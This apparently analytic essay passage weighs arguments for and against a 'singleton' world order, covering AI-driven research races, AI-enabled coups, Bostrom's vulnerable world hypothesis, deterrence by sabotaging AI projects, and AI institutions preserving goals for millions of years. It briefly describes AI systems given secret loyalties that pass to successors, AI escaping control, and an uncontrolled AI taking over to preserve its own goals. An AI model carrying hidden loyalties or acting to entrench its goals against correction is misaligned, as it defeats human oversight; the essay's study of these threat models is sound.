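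If two companies start level and one doubles its pace while the other continues as before, after a year the faster company is ahead by a year's progress at the old pace. If it works at only 1.4 times the old pace, its lead is about five months' progress. But METR examined only one company, and its rivals may have sped up just as much. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of AI capabilities, and attributed it to reasoning models, which several companies make.

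Even if everyone speeds up together, a short delay will matter more. If progress is twice as fast as it used to be, a rival six months behind lacks what was once a year's progress. If it is ten times as fast, the rival lacks five years' worth. Today's near-tie is therefore good evidence that nobody has a decisive advantage now, but much weaker evidence that nobody will have one after AI has taken over most AI research. Companies also use some models internally before releasing them, so a tie between released models could hide a gap between unreleased ones.

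So far, events fit Hanson's picture better than Yudkowsky's. Several large companies have advanced side by side for years, in full view of governments and one another. Doubling the pace of research is also very different from an AI doubling its abilities in an hour. But AI now seems to speed up the development of better AI, which is the process Yudkowsky expected to produce a winner.

A government could also turn a company's lead into a national one. In the 2008 debate, Carl Shulman doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave such a company in private hands. The lead between countries may therefore matter most, and a tie between two American companies is no evidence about the size of that lead.

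### Conquest and coups

Nuclear-armed rivals could destroy a country that tried to conquer the world without a technological lead. Taking over a country that is already powerful may be easier. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove one of the main obstacles to such a takeover, the plotters' need for many other people to cooperate.

They describe three ways around this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone at an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty, and those systems might pass it on to later ones, including those the army buys. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan the coup, hack its opponents or design new weapons. As safeguards, the three authors recommend checking AI systems for secret loyalties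 and giving several independent bodies access to the most powerful ones.

A successful coup would give the plotters one country, so they would still have to subdue the others. Suppose they have a 10 per cent chance of taking over a leading country, and then a 10 per cent chance of dominating the rest of the world. The chance of both is 1 per cent. But an AI that can replace a whole army might also be a great help against foreign armies. If this raised the second chance to 50 per cent, the combined chance would be 5 per cent. Safeguards against a coup in Washington or Beijing therefore also make a world dictatorship less likely.

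### Consent after a catastrophe

Countries might instead create a singleton by agreement. Bostrom suggests that support for one could grow slowly if problems that only a singleton can solve became more pressing, and that a war with weapons of mass destruction could make it grow faster. The League of Nations was founded after the First World War and the United Nations after the Second. Wendt similarly thinks that the memory of a regional nuclear war might persuade states to accept a common authority.

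History supports only part of this argument. Disasters have repeatedly led countries to create new institutions, but not to give up their armies. The strongest countries did not accept an authority above them after either world war. Decisions of the League of Nations' council generally had to be unanimous, and the UN Charter gave five countries a veto in the Security Council. Covid-19 killed many millions of people, but the pandemic agreement that World Health Organization members adopted in 2025 leaves lockdowns and vaccination to national governments.

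A much worse disaster might have a different effect, but it would not necessarily lead countries to agree to a singleton. Survivors might blame a particular country and refuse to share a government with it, or they might be too poor and scattered to govern the world. A catastrophe could lead to consent only if it were terrible enough to change minds but left governments able to negotiate and keep an agreement.

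A singleton could form by agreement without a disaster happening first. Yudkowsky proposed, as a fallback if no AI could improve itself quickly enough to take over, that uploaded minds set up a constitutional "operating system" for the world, perhaps controlled by majority vote. But the founders would still have to persuade the strongest powers to join, and those powers could refuse.

### Converging values

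A singleton could also form through shared values, as in Bostrom's example, without anyone seizing power or signing a treaty. Such convergence is more plausible if there are moral truths that careful thinkers tend to discover, much as mathematicians in different countries arrive at the same theorems. It could also happen for worse reasons, for example if everyone took advice from similar AI systems and gradually absorbed the same outlook.

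Values have sometimes converged. In 1750 slavery was legal in much of the world, and now no country's law allows people to own slaves. But this took more than two centuries and came about partly through force rather than persuasion, including the actions of Britain's navy and the American Civil War. A shared ban on slavery has also not stopped countries from fighting over territory.

Convergence could produce a singleton by itself only if it reached nearly everyone who could do serious damage. If 99 countries wanted the same future and the hundredth had a large nuclear arsenal, the 99 would still have to bargain with it. Partial convergence seems more likely to help indirectly. It could make people more willing to consent to a world government, or make a dominant coalition less likely to split.

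### The costs of forming or preventing one

Trying to form a singleton could be dangerous even if nobody succeeded. In his essay "Total Tech Wars", Hanson worried about what people would do if they merely expected a single winner. A group that believes its rivals want total victory may refuse to cooperate with them, suppress dissent at home and put all its resources into winning. Its rivals then have reason to do the same. Hanson concluded that a total war exists "exactly when any substantial group believes it exists".

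Suppose two countries can either trade or fight over a new technology. Each gets 3 if both trade and 1 if both fight. If only one fights, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that thinks its rival will fight with probability *p* expects 3(1 − *p*) from trading and 2(1 − *p*) + *p* from fighting, so it fights if *p* is more than a half. Alarming speeches that raised *p* from 40 to 60 per cent could therefore start a war that both countries would rather have avoided. But if attacking a peaceful rival were worth 4 instead of 2, the countries would be in the same dilemma as states A and B, and calmer speeches would not help. Yudkowsky thought AI was like the second case.

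Yudkowsky also objected to the phrase "total war". He said that he had no wish to fight the world and was happy to trade with it, and that his project had "yet to stab a single person in the throat". Hanson answered that the danger depends on how others see the project. A person who steps on an ant may not think of it as war, but he could be badly hurt if he announced his plan to step on it and had greatly underestimated the ant. Similarly, Hanson argued, AI projects that plan to take over the world but turn out to be unable to could provoke a harmful conflict for nothing.

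Hanson said he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition if he accepted Yudkowsky's assumptions about how quickly an AI could take over. They disagreed mainly about those assumptions. But Hanson warned that people are biased towards seeing technology as a war. Governments have wasted a lot of money on races they thought their regions had to win, and they tend to overestimate both the benefit of being first and the harm of letting others lead.

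Bostrom agreed that forming a singleton could have drawbacks and risks, especially if one nation tried to do it by force while others were still strong. He thought people who saw this might resist, making a singleton less likely. But he added that trying to prevent one can also have drawbacks and risks. If a country was about to gain a decisive lead in AI, its rivals might have to bomb its data centres to stop it, which could start the war they feared. And if someone was going to gain such a lead anyway, blocking a singleton designed by all the powers together would lead to one designed by the winner alone.

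## The argument that a singleton would bring existential security

Creating a singleton could start a war, and a bad one could enslave everybody. The main reason to consider one anyway is that humanity may not last without it. The argument for this, most of which comes from Bostrom's papers, has four premises:

1. Humanity will last only if existential risk falls to a low level and stays low.
2. Much of that risk comes from failures of coordination.
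3. Only a singleton can solve those coordination problems reliably.
4. A singleton would not add as much risk as it removed.

If all four are true, humanity has a better chance of lasting with a singleton than without one. Campaigning for one now might still be unwise. Bostrom treated which policies to pursue today as a separate question.

### Why the risk has to keep falling

In a 2020 book, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next century at one in six. This was his personal judgment, and such judgments can become outdated quickly. In the same book, he wrote that a great-power war that decade seemed "almost unthinkable", but he later wrote that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers substantially closer to such a war.

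The figure is still useful for showing how risk accumulates. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, the chance of surviving ten centuries would be (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16 per cent. Jebari and Adler (2025) make the same calculation in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* and get an 84 per cent chance of extinction within a thousand years. Even a much lower risk would eventually lead to extinction if it never fell. *What is existential security?*, a forum post that collects Ord's remarks on the subject, includes his example of a constant 1 per cent risk per century. Humanity would then last another 100 centuries on average, about 5 per cent of the time it has already survived.

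| Risk per century | Chance of surviving ten centuries | Chance of never having a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at one in six | 16% | 0 |
| Starts at one in six, falls by a tenth each century | 31% | 17% |
| Starts at one in six, halves each century | 70% | 70% |
| Stays at 1% | 90% | 0 |
| Starts at 1%, falls by a tenth each century | 94% | 90% |

The chance of surviving for ever is above zero only if the risks of all future centuries add up to a finite total. If the risk starts at one in six and halves each century, the total is 1/6 + 1/12 + 1/24 + ..., or 1/3. If the risk never falls, the total grows without limit. Nearly all the danger in the halving case comes in the first few centuries, so a delay in reducing the risk would make survival much less likely. If the risk stayed at one in six for one extra century before it began to halve, the chance of surviving for ever would drop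 from 70 to 58 per cent.

Strictly speaking, the risk doesn't have to fall for ever, because nothing can last for ever. The forum post gives the example of a constant risk of 1 in 100 trillion per year, which would add up to only about 1 per cent over a trillion years. But the first premise holds for any level of risk we could realistically expect to reach soon.

Many people who study existential risks believe that humanity is in a "time of perils", which will last a few centuries and be followed by enduring safety. The philosopher David Thorstad has objected that they rarely explain why the risk should fall so far, beyond vague suggestions such as growing wisdom. Jebari and Adler offer a specific explanation in reply. They expect a "world system of governance" to emerge within a century or two and to make great-power war, arms races and failures of cooperation much less likely.

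Such a system would still have to keep reducing the risk. If it cut the risk to 2 per cent per century and left it there, humanity would last 50 centuries on average. Ord thinks that continued reductions may be easier than they sound, because a good institution or a better understanding of a danger continues to help in later centuries. Humanity may also run out of dangerous new technologies to invent.

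### Bostrom's four problems

Bostrom lists four coordination problems that may have no solution while the world has many independent top-level powers. One is the arms race, which is costly even if it never leads to war. Jebari and Adler note that the world spent 2.4 trillion dollars on its armed forces in 2023. Arms races also make states hasty and careless. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, which could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox, accidentally released anthrax in 1979.

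Rivalry can make a state accept risks it would otherwise find absurd. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) retell this story in *Superintelligence Strategy* and fear that officials in an AI race might accept a 10 per cent or higher chance of losing control.

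Suppose a state values winning the race at 100, losing it at 20 and extinction at 0. A rival is about to win, but the state could win first by launching an AI that might escape control and kill everyone. Launching is worth more than losing as long as the risk of extinction is below 80 per cent. A singleton would have no rival, so it could wait for a safer design. If it valued waiting at 99, it would launch early only if the risk was below 1 per cent.

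Bostrom's second problem is a race to colonise space, which Hanson (1998) modelled mathematically in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. In his model, colonists settle at a star, use its resources to grow, and launch "seeds" towards other stars. Nobody can enforce property rights over unoccupied stars, so each belongs to whoever arrives first. The first colonists may have many different values, but only those who expand fastest stay at the frontier. If a single-minded colony needs 1,000 years to settle the next star and one that spends some of its resources on music needs 1,100, then after 11,000 years the first is eleven stars out and the second is ten. The gap keeps growing, and the single-minded colonists get every new star.

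Life at this frontier would be harsh. Hanson calculated that, on average, only one of all the seeds a colony launches would survive to found another colony. His later essay, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008), describes colonists who have few luxuries and neglect what happens to a star once their seeds have left.

He also explains why a government would have to act early. While the region near Earth is still growing and innovating quickly, it can send richer and more advanced forces to overtake colonists who break the rules. Once progress slows, the colonists' head start becomes permanent, because nothing can travel faster than light. A singleton that formed after they had scattered would be too late to control them.

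Hanson claimed only that there was at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5 per cent of our descendants. He assumed, for example, that colonising a star uses up resources that nobody can quickly reuse. If launching seeds took only a small part of a star's resources, music lovers could race outwards as fast as anyone and start playing once the frontier had moved on, so the race would waste much less.

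The third problem is extreme inequality. One state, group or person might gain a decisive lead in technology and use it to harm everyone else or take most of the world's resources. The winner might then form a singleton that serves only its founder. Bostrom's remedy is to create a fairer singleton first. Ten equal competitors should find this attractive if each would rather have a guaranteed tenth of the future than a one in ten chance of all of it, but a competitor who was confident of winning might not.

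The fourth is harmful evolution. Natural selection produced creatures who enjoy jokes and friendship, but it may not always favour such creatures. Bostrom described two ways it could stop doing so. In the first, uploads hire specialised mental modules to do their arithmetic, their talking and eventually their decision-making, because those who do everything themselves cannot compete. The economy becomes a network of modules trading with one another, perhaps with no conscious being left to enjoy the wealth. In the second, minds remain conscious but do only repetitive work.

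Small differences in growth would be enough to cause this. If people who make time for play start as 99 per cent of the population and grow by 1 per cent a year, while people who only work grow by 2 per cent, the players will fall to 1 per cent in about 930 years. Uploads could copy themselves far faster. If the workers among them doubled every ten days and the players every twenty, the same change would take about nine months.

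A singleton could tax those who only work and subsidise those who also play until both groups grew equally fast. Unlike a single country that tried this, a singleton would have no rivals that could outgrow it.

The invention of farming suggests that competition can lead humanity to a future nobody chose. Assadi points out that early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers usually won when the two groups fought over territory. Few people today would want to go back to hunting and gathering, so an unchosen future is not always bad. Competition would cause an existential catastrophe only if it permanently removed most of what makes life worthwhile, and Assadi leaves open how likely that is.

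### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom later argued more generally, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), that the present world order is unsafe. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks this has been luck, because people can't put a ball back and have not been especially careful about which ones they draw.

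His main example is "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough, Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to stop their research without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. Governments could not have confiscated all the world's glass and metal. Sooner or later, people with a grudge, a delusion or a plan for extortion would have begun destroying cities.

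The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so would badly harm them. Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of the world economy for over a decade. Humanity could recover from some such disasters, so the hypothesis could be true even if existential risk were low.

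| Example | What goes wrong | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | A few people in every million choose to cause mass destruction | Policing that stops them beforehand |
| Safe first strike | Whoever attacks first survives almost unharmed, so each power is afraid to wait | A global authority that can disarm every power |
| Worse global warming | Billions of small, profitable actions add up to a disaster | A global authority that makes every state restrict them |
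| Surprising strangelets | A physics experiment that everyone believed safe turns the planet into an exotic form of matter | More caution, if anybody suspects the danger |

Bostrom thinks that more than one person in a million may be impossible to deter from mass destruction, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. He guesses that halving their number would reduce this kind of danger by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers a new weapon would require. If the number required is equally likely to fall within any of the thirteen doublings between 1 and 8,192, halving the number of potential attackers makes a difference in only one of the thirteen cases, or about 8 per cent.

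Stopping every one of them would require extraordinary surveillance. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones, around the neck. AI systems monitor the recordings and alert human officers when someone does something suspicious. At 140 dollars per person per year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of the world's income.

Bostrom says that his argument gives one reason for stronger policing and global governance, and that the strength of this reason depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true. Some readers have taken the argument as a proposal, but he says he is not judging whether this reason outweighs the reasons against. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His firmer recommendations are modest. For example, a few closely monitored companies could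 make DNA to order so that nobody else needs a machine for making it, and researchers could develop protective technologies before the dangerous ones they protect against.

The global authority he has in mind could also be fairly limited. It would need to prevent great-power wars and control the most dangerous technologies, but not make states cooperate on anything else. This is close to a minimal singleton. For the hypothesis, even one superpower able to impose a plan on everyone else in an emergency would be enough, whether or not it had any right to do so.

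Bostrom argues that if states wait until someone draws a black ball, there might not be time to respond. A laboratory could publish a result one week and a blogger could explain how to turn it into a weapon the next, but a worldwide surveillance system would take years to build. He suggests that states could build one in advance and leave it mostly unused, though he concedes that this would make oppression more likely.

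Hanson replied in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018). He accepted that it is worth looking for new benefits of stronger government but said people should look just as hard for new dangers. He doubted that small groups are becoming more destructive, since he had never seen a data series that showed it. He worried that extreme and unlikely scenarios would lead to bad policy, just as lawyers say hard cases make bad law.

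His point about data is a good answer to anyone who thinks the trend is already obvious, but it is weaker against the hypothesis itself, because a single invention could be disastrous without any gradual trend beforehand. If nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make, statistics from 1932 would not have shown the danger. There is also now some evidence about what small groups could do, as distinct from what they have done. Hendrycks and colleagues report that some AI systems without safeguards already outperform experts on many virology tests.

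Some dangers don't come from a lack of coordination. In the strangelets example, a perfectly united humanity would run the same experiment, because everyone would believe it was safe. A singleton could also build a misaligned AI by mistake. But coordination matters even for some natural dangers. Jebari and Adler cite the astronomer Carl Sagan's argument that a system for deflecting asteroids would increase the risk of extinction in a world without trusted global institutions, since whoever can push an asteroid away from the Earth may also be able to push one towards it.

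If coordination failures cause 80 per cent of a one-in-six risk per century, and a singleton prevents 90 per cent of those failures, the risk falls to about 4.7 per cent. The chance of surviving ten centuries rises from 16 to 62 per cent, but humanity would still last only about 21 centuries on average unless the singleton also reduced the remaining risk.

### Treaties, deterrence, halts and defence

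The argument's most disputed premise is that a singleton is the only reliable remedy. Assadi names two other ways to control competition: strong coordination between several powers, and technology that makes defence much easier than attack. Someone who is sure that only a singleton can help must therefore be sure that both of these will fail. If a world government, such coordination and such defences each had an even chance of failing to appear, given that the others had failed, the chance of having none of them would be 1/8.

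Bostrom partly credits treaties for the fact that only nine states have nuclear weapons, but treaties did far less to restrain the states that had them first. The two superpowers had about 70,000 warheads at the peak in 1986, although both knew how dangerous this was and could have saved more than ten trillion dollars by disarming. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons but kept making them, since the treaty provided for no inspections.

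A treaty must also keep working for a very long time. If each of ten powers has a 99.9 per cent chance of complying in any given year, the chance that all ten comply for a century is only 37 per cent. This would matter less if the others could detect a breach and respond before it did much harm. Daniel Deudney's plan for mutual restraint, which Jebari and Adler describe, is partly meant to ensure this. States would slow down and separate the means of destruction, and nobody could use a weapon without the agreement of several different authorities. For example, a missile might need one key from its owner and another from a foreign inspector. A government that wanted to cheat would first have to seize the second key, which would warn everyone else.

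Deterrence requires less trust. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", under which any state that bids for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might corrupt its software, or bomb its data centres if that failed. The three writers think the leading powers are already in this situation, because AI projects are so easy to sabotage. To keep it from turning into a wider war, they recommend that states announce in advance how they would respond to each step, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside them.

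A state could accept this arrangement without giving up any sovereignty, which makes it much easier to establish than a world government. But it has to work every time. If ten states or companies made a serious bid over the next century, and sabotage had a 95 per cent chance of stopping each one, the chance of stopping all ten would be only about 60 per cent. The threat might discourage most of them from trying, but only if everyone knew what counted as a bid, which might be hard to define. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, and it is unclear whether a rival should bomb a data centre when research speeds up by a factor of two, five or ten.

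Deterrence also depends on technology that can change. By the mid-1960s, each superpower could be fairly sure of hitting back after a nuclear attack, largely because its missile submarines were so hard to find. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI might make the ocean "transparent" and reveal the submarines, which would come close to the safe first strike Bostrom describes. Because no threat will deter a terrorist who is willing to die, they also propose tracking advanced AI chips to keep them away from such people.

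They are more dismissive of an international halt to AI development. They argue that armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger the halt, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of carrying on in secret. This is a strong objection to a voluntary pause, but their own plan weakens it against an enforced one. If governments can reliably track advanced chips, they can use the same information to check whether anyone is training a forbidden system.

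A halt of this kind could gain time, but it would become harder to sustain as chips improved and researchers learned to do more with fewer of them. Bostrom thinks that halting all technological development would require an end to nearly all inventive activity everywhere, and that this permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe.

Better defences would be the most attractive alternative, because people could live as they liked without having to agree with their neighbours. A city that could cheaply filter viruses from its air would have much less to fear from a distant laboratory. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers currently have the advantage in biology and in cyberattacks on power grids and water systems. A virus spreads while researchers look for a cure, and operators of old equipment may leave known flaws unrepaired for years. Better vaccines or automatic repairs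 could change this, but nobody knows whether defenders will eventually gain the advantage.

Even excellent defences would not solve all four of Bostrom's problems. In his essay on the frontier, Hanson assumed that settled colonies could easily fight off invaders. In his scenario, colonists still raced for stars that nobody yet owned, because strong defences protect only what people already have.

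### When cooperation amounts to a singleton

An alternative to a singleton may still count as one under Bostrom's broader definition, which includes any world order able to solve the major coordination problems. For example, if a treaty among ten great powers prevented every arms race for centuries, a critic might cite it as proof that humanity never needed a singleton, but the treaty order would be a singleton under this definition.

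If "singleton" means any arrangement that reliably solves these problems, the premise that only a singleton can solve them is true by definition. It then doesn't support a world government in particular, because Deudney's system of shared keys would also count as a singleton if it worked. If "singleton" means one agency that can overrule everyone else, the premise is a claim about politics that successful treaties or defences would refute.

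Either meaning is legitimate, but the argument fails if it switches between them. Someone might show that the world needs reliable coordination, call this a singleton, and conclude that the world needs a single government with an army. Jebari and Adler avoid this mistake by defending only a world system of governance, which could be anything from a voluntary union of sovereign states to a centralised world state. They argue that all of these systems would reduce the risk of extinction in similar ways. Their evidence therefore supports much closer cooperation but doesn't show that it must come from one supreme agency.

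The choice of meaning also affects the last premise. Creating a world dictator is much more dangerous than creating a treaty among ten powers. Anyone who uses the broad meaning to show that a singleton is necessary must also ask how risky each arrangement it covers would be.

### One point of failure

A single decision-maker's mistakes would affect everyone. Bostrom acknowledged this danger, writing that "all the eggs are in one basket." If one country adopts a ruinous policy, others can avoid it, but a world government captured by an extreme ideology or a special interest might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

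Whether a singleton would be safer than ten independent powers depends on the danger. If any of the ten could release a virus that kills everyone, and each has a 2 per cent chance of doing so in a century, the chance that at least one does is about 18 per cent. A singleton that ran every dangerous laboratory and had a 5 per cent chance of releasing the virus would be much safer. But a singleton would be more dangerous if the risk were worldwide tyranny. If each of ten independent countries has a 10 per cent chance of becoming a tyranny, the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion, whereas a singleton with the same chance of becoming a tyranny would have a 10 per cent chance of leaving nobody free. Real countries influence one another, so their chances are not independent, but the difference would still be large.

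A singleton therefore helps most where one failure anywhere would kill everyone, and does the most harm where humanity would be safe as long as one society got things right. This is another reason to give it few powers.

Bostrom argues that a good singleton could keep different societies within its domain, in reply to the worry that it would stake the world's future on one system. One province could try a new economic system while its neighbours kept the old one. If the experiment failed, the others could learn from it and take in anyone who left. This would reduce the danger of the whole world stagnating at once.

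Such diversity would protect much less against a failure by the singleton itself. All the provinces would depend on the same agency to control viruses and AI, because it could not safely let them experiment in those areas. If the agency made a fatal mistake there, their different schools and economies would not save them. A bad singleton might also shut down the unusual societies first.

Creating a singleton could also be dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a proposal for an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence and gain a monopoly on power. They object that satellites would easily spot such a project and that China would not wait for it to succeed. *Singleton* also suggests, from an informal look at history, that regimes are especially likely to get worse just after a violent or dramatic change. If so, a world government formed through conquest would probably be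 more dangerous than one formed by consent, even if both had the same constitution.

We can combine these dangers into one number, the chance that creating a singleton leads to a permanent tyranny or some other existential catastrophe. How high a chance is worth accepting depends on the risk humanity would face without a singleton. Suppose that a singleton that avoids these disasters cuts the risk from everything else to 1 per cent per century, which gives humanity a 90 per cent chance of surviving the next ten centuries. If the risk would otherwise stay at one in six per century, humanity has only a 16 per cent chance without a singleton, so creating one is better unless the chance of disaster is above about 82 per cent. But if the risk would have halved each century anyway, humanity already has a 70 per cent chance, and creating a singleton is worse if the chance of disaster is above about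 22 per cent.

Bryan Caplan thought that a world with only one country would have a 25 per cent chance of falling under lasting totalitarian rule. On these figures, that risk would be acceptable in the first case and slightly too high in the second. The choice depends partly on how safe humanity could become by other means, so showing that a singleton would reduce the present risk is not enough to justify one.

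The same sum shows which improvements to a singleton's design would affect the case for creating one. Full transparency might make a world government less likely to become tyrannical, but *Singleton* points out that showing an open government is safer than a secretive one does not show that either is worth having. In the second case above, reducing the chance of disaster from 30 to 20 per cent would change the answer. Reducing it from 60 to 50 per cent would save many lives if someone had already decided to create a singleton, but it would not be a reason to create one.

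## The argument that a singleton would make errors permanent

A singleton that ended war might also preserve its founders' mistakes. People who fear this argue that any founding design will contain serious errors, and that societies correct their errors largely because they have rivals, their members can leave, and they can learn from other societies. A singleton would remove these pressures, and advanced technology could let it last indefinitely, which would make the errors permanent.

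A singleton could make this kind of error without being tyrannical. A well-meaning and popular world government could, for example, forbid a harmless way of life or allow cruelty to animals for a million years.

### Errors in the founding design

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of AI trained in the 1960s, with moral defects that many people at the time would not have recognised. In 1960, sex between men was a crime in Britain and in every American state. If the great powers had founded a world government that year and given it AI judges, the judges would probably have enforced this law, and most citizens would have approved. People today presumably also have moral blind spots that they can't identify.

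Founders can also be wrong about questions they have studied carefully. If they settle 20 hard questions in a constitution, with a 95 per cent chance of getting each one right, they have only a 36 per cent chance of getting them all right. If they settle five and leave the rest open, the chance rises to 77 per cent. But they would have to decide at least who controls the weapons and how people can change the rules, and a mistake about either would make other mistakes harder to correct.

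A design with errors might still be good enough. *Singleton* proposes the modest standard that a singleton is acceptable if it is at least as good as any developed democracy today. Founders could plausibly meet that standard, since existing democracies have met it despite their flaws. But a government that is good by today's standards might look very bad to people in a thousand years, if they are free to develop better standards.

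### Five processes that limit the damage

Bostrom listed five processes that limit the damage when a single state goes wrong, and argued that they would not operate in a bad singleton. In a good singleton that kept varied societies within its domain, most of the five could still correct the errors of one society, but not those of the singleton itself.

| Process | Example | Inside a singleton with varied provinces |
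|---|---|---|
| Better-run rivals overtake the state | West Germany became far richer than East Germany | Provinces can overtake one another, but nobody can overtake the singleton |
| Other states invade or intervene | Vietnam's army drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia in 1979 | The singleton can intervene in a province, but nobody can intervene against the singleton |
| People emigrate | Thousands of East Germans left through Hungary in 1989 | People can change provinces if the singleton lets them, but cannot leave its domain |
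| Foreign science and technology filter in | Soviet biologists returned to genetics in the 1960s, after geneticists abroad had kept the science going through a Soviet ban | Provinces can learn from one another, except in fields the singleton closes everywhere |
| Other societies serve as models for reform | New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, and campaigners elsewhere could point to the result | Provinces can copy each other's laws, but nobody can point to a better singleton |

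Intervention might even work better under a singleton than it does now. Vietnam acted only after the Khmer Rouge had been in power for more than three years and had attacked Vietnamese villages. A singleton that cared about Cambodians could have stopped the killing within days.

Ideas borrowed from its provinces could still help a singleton that is wrong. A province might invent a less intrusive way to inspect laboratories, and the singleton might adopt it. But this works only if the singleton permits the experiment and is willing to learn from it. In a world of separate states, richer rivals, foreign armies and emigration can also put pressure on a regime that refuses to learn. A singleton has no internal substitute for these pressures, even if it is diverse.

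It is hard to tell how much societies depend on outside pressure. *Singleton* asks whether nineteenth-century Britain would have become more democratic without the example of revolutionary France, and allows that it might have done so sooner without that example. It suggests studying isolated societies, such as Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who severely restricted foreign contact from the 1630s. Their family kept power until 1868, fifteen years after American warships arrived to demand trade. This fits the view that regimes without rivals last longer. But Japan's towns and commerce grew under the Tokugawa, and its scholars learned European medicine from Dutch books, so the country was neither static nor fully isolated. Large, isolated, recent democracies would be the most useful evidence, but there are no good examples.

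Some regimes have also improved from within. *Singleton* cites the fall of Robespierre in France and the changes after the deaths of Stalin and Mao. It concludes from an informal look at history that dictatorships are not very stable. Caplan attributed much of the communist reform to the example of freer countries, so these cases do not clearly show what would happen if there were no freer countries.

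Suppose that each year a society has a 2 per cent chance of correcting a particular error because of outside pressure, and another 1 per cent chance of correcting it through its own politics. The error will last about 33 years on average. Without outside pressure it will last about 100 years, which is much worse for the people who live with it but far from permanent. The error becomes permanent only if the society also loses the ability to correct it through its own politics.

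### How machines could preserve goals for millions of years

Artificial general intelligence could make a singleton's errors permanent if, as Finnveden and colleagues argue, institutions built from it could keep pursuing the same goals for millions and plausibly trillions of years. They argue that this would be technologically feasible, but don't predict whether anyone will choose to do it.

The argument begins with exact copying. Human officials learn a constitution's meaning from their predecessors. If each generation passed on 99 per cent of what the founders meant, only about 2 per cent would be left after 400 generations, or ten thousand years. A machine can make perfect copies of both the text and the AI that interprets it. Copying the AI matters more, because the text can be interpreted in many ways.

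Stored data can decay, but machines can correct the damage. Suppose a regime keeps three copies of a file and compares them once a year. If one copy differs from the other two, the machines restore it to match them. If each character in each copy has a one in a million chance of being damaged in a year, the chance that a given character is damaged in two copies in the same year is about three in a trillion. With more copies, the chance that the character is damaged in most of them would be smaller still.

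Keeping the copies in different places protects them from accidents. A single site with a 1 per cent chance of destruction each year has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving a thousand years. With ten such sites, and survivors that rebuild any lost site within the year, the regime loses everything only if all ten are destroyed in the same year. If the failures are independent, the chance of this is 1 in 100 billion billion per year. But a war or a faulty order could destroy all ten at once. If the chance of that is one in a million each year, the regime has only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years, however many copies it keeps at each site.

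The AIs that run the government also have to learn, for example about new weapons, and learning might change their goals. The philosopher William MacAskill, who summarises the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), suggests reloading the original AI from storage to check that the working ones still have the goals they started with. He compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the United States Constitution means.

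This check may be difficult because an AI built in 2040 may not understand what a system built in 9000 is doing. Each version could instead check only its immediate successor. But if each check had a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing a change of goals, the chance of getting through 10,000 upgrades without missing one would again be 37 per cent. The regime could avoid this by refusing to upgrade. A singleton could do so safely because, unlike a country with rivals, it would have no one to overtake it.

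The last step of the argument is that a singleton's ruler might never be replaced. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and filling the army, the police and the Soviet Union's ruling committee with copies. Stalin would never have died, and no reformer could have risen through the ranks to succeed him.

The argument assumes that people can build such an AI, make it reliably pursue the goals they choose, and give it enough power to defend itself. It also assumes that nothing from outside, such as an alien civilisation, destroys the institution. Lasting for trillions of years would require moving to other stars, since the Sun will probably make the Earth uninhabitable within about a billion years. The most doubtful assumption at present is that the AI would reliably pursue the chosen goals. But a regime that failed to control its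 AI would not necessarily become easier to reform, because the AI might take over and use the same methods to preserve its own goals.

### MacAskill on path-dependence

MacAskill argues that something decided this century could last for millions of years, even though history so far has been full of upheaval. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles in one slot. In his view, values and governments have kept changing because rulers died, could not choose their successors' values, and kept facing unexpected events. Technology could remove each of these causes.

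He prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" to "lock-in", by which he means an effect that could easily not have happened, that lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's remaining life, and that predictably makes the future better or worse. The term covers the case of a ruler who could change course in any year but never does. The ruler's mistakes would affect people in much the same way as if the ruler were unable to change.

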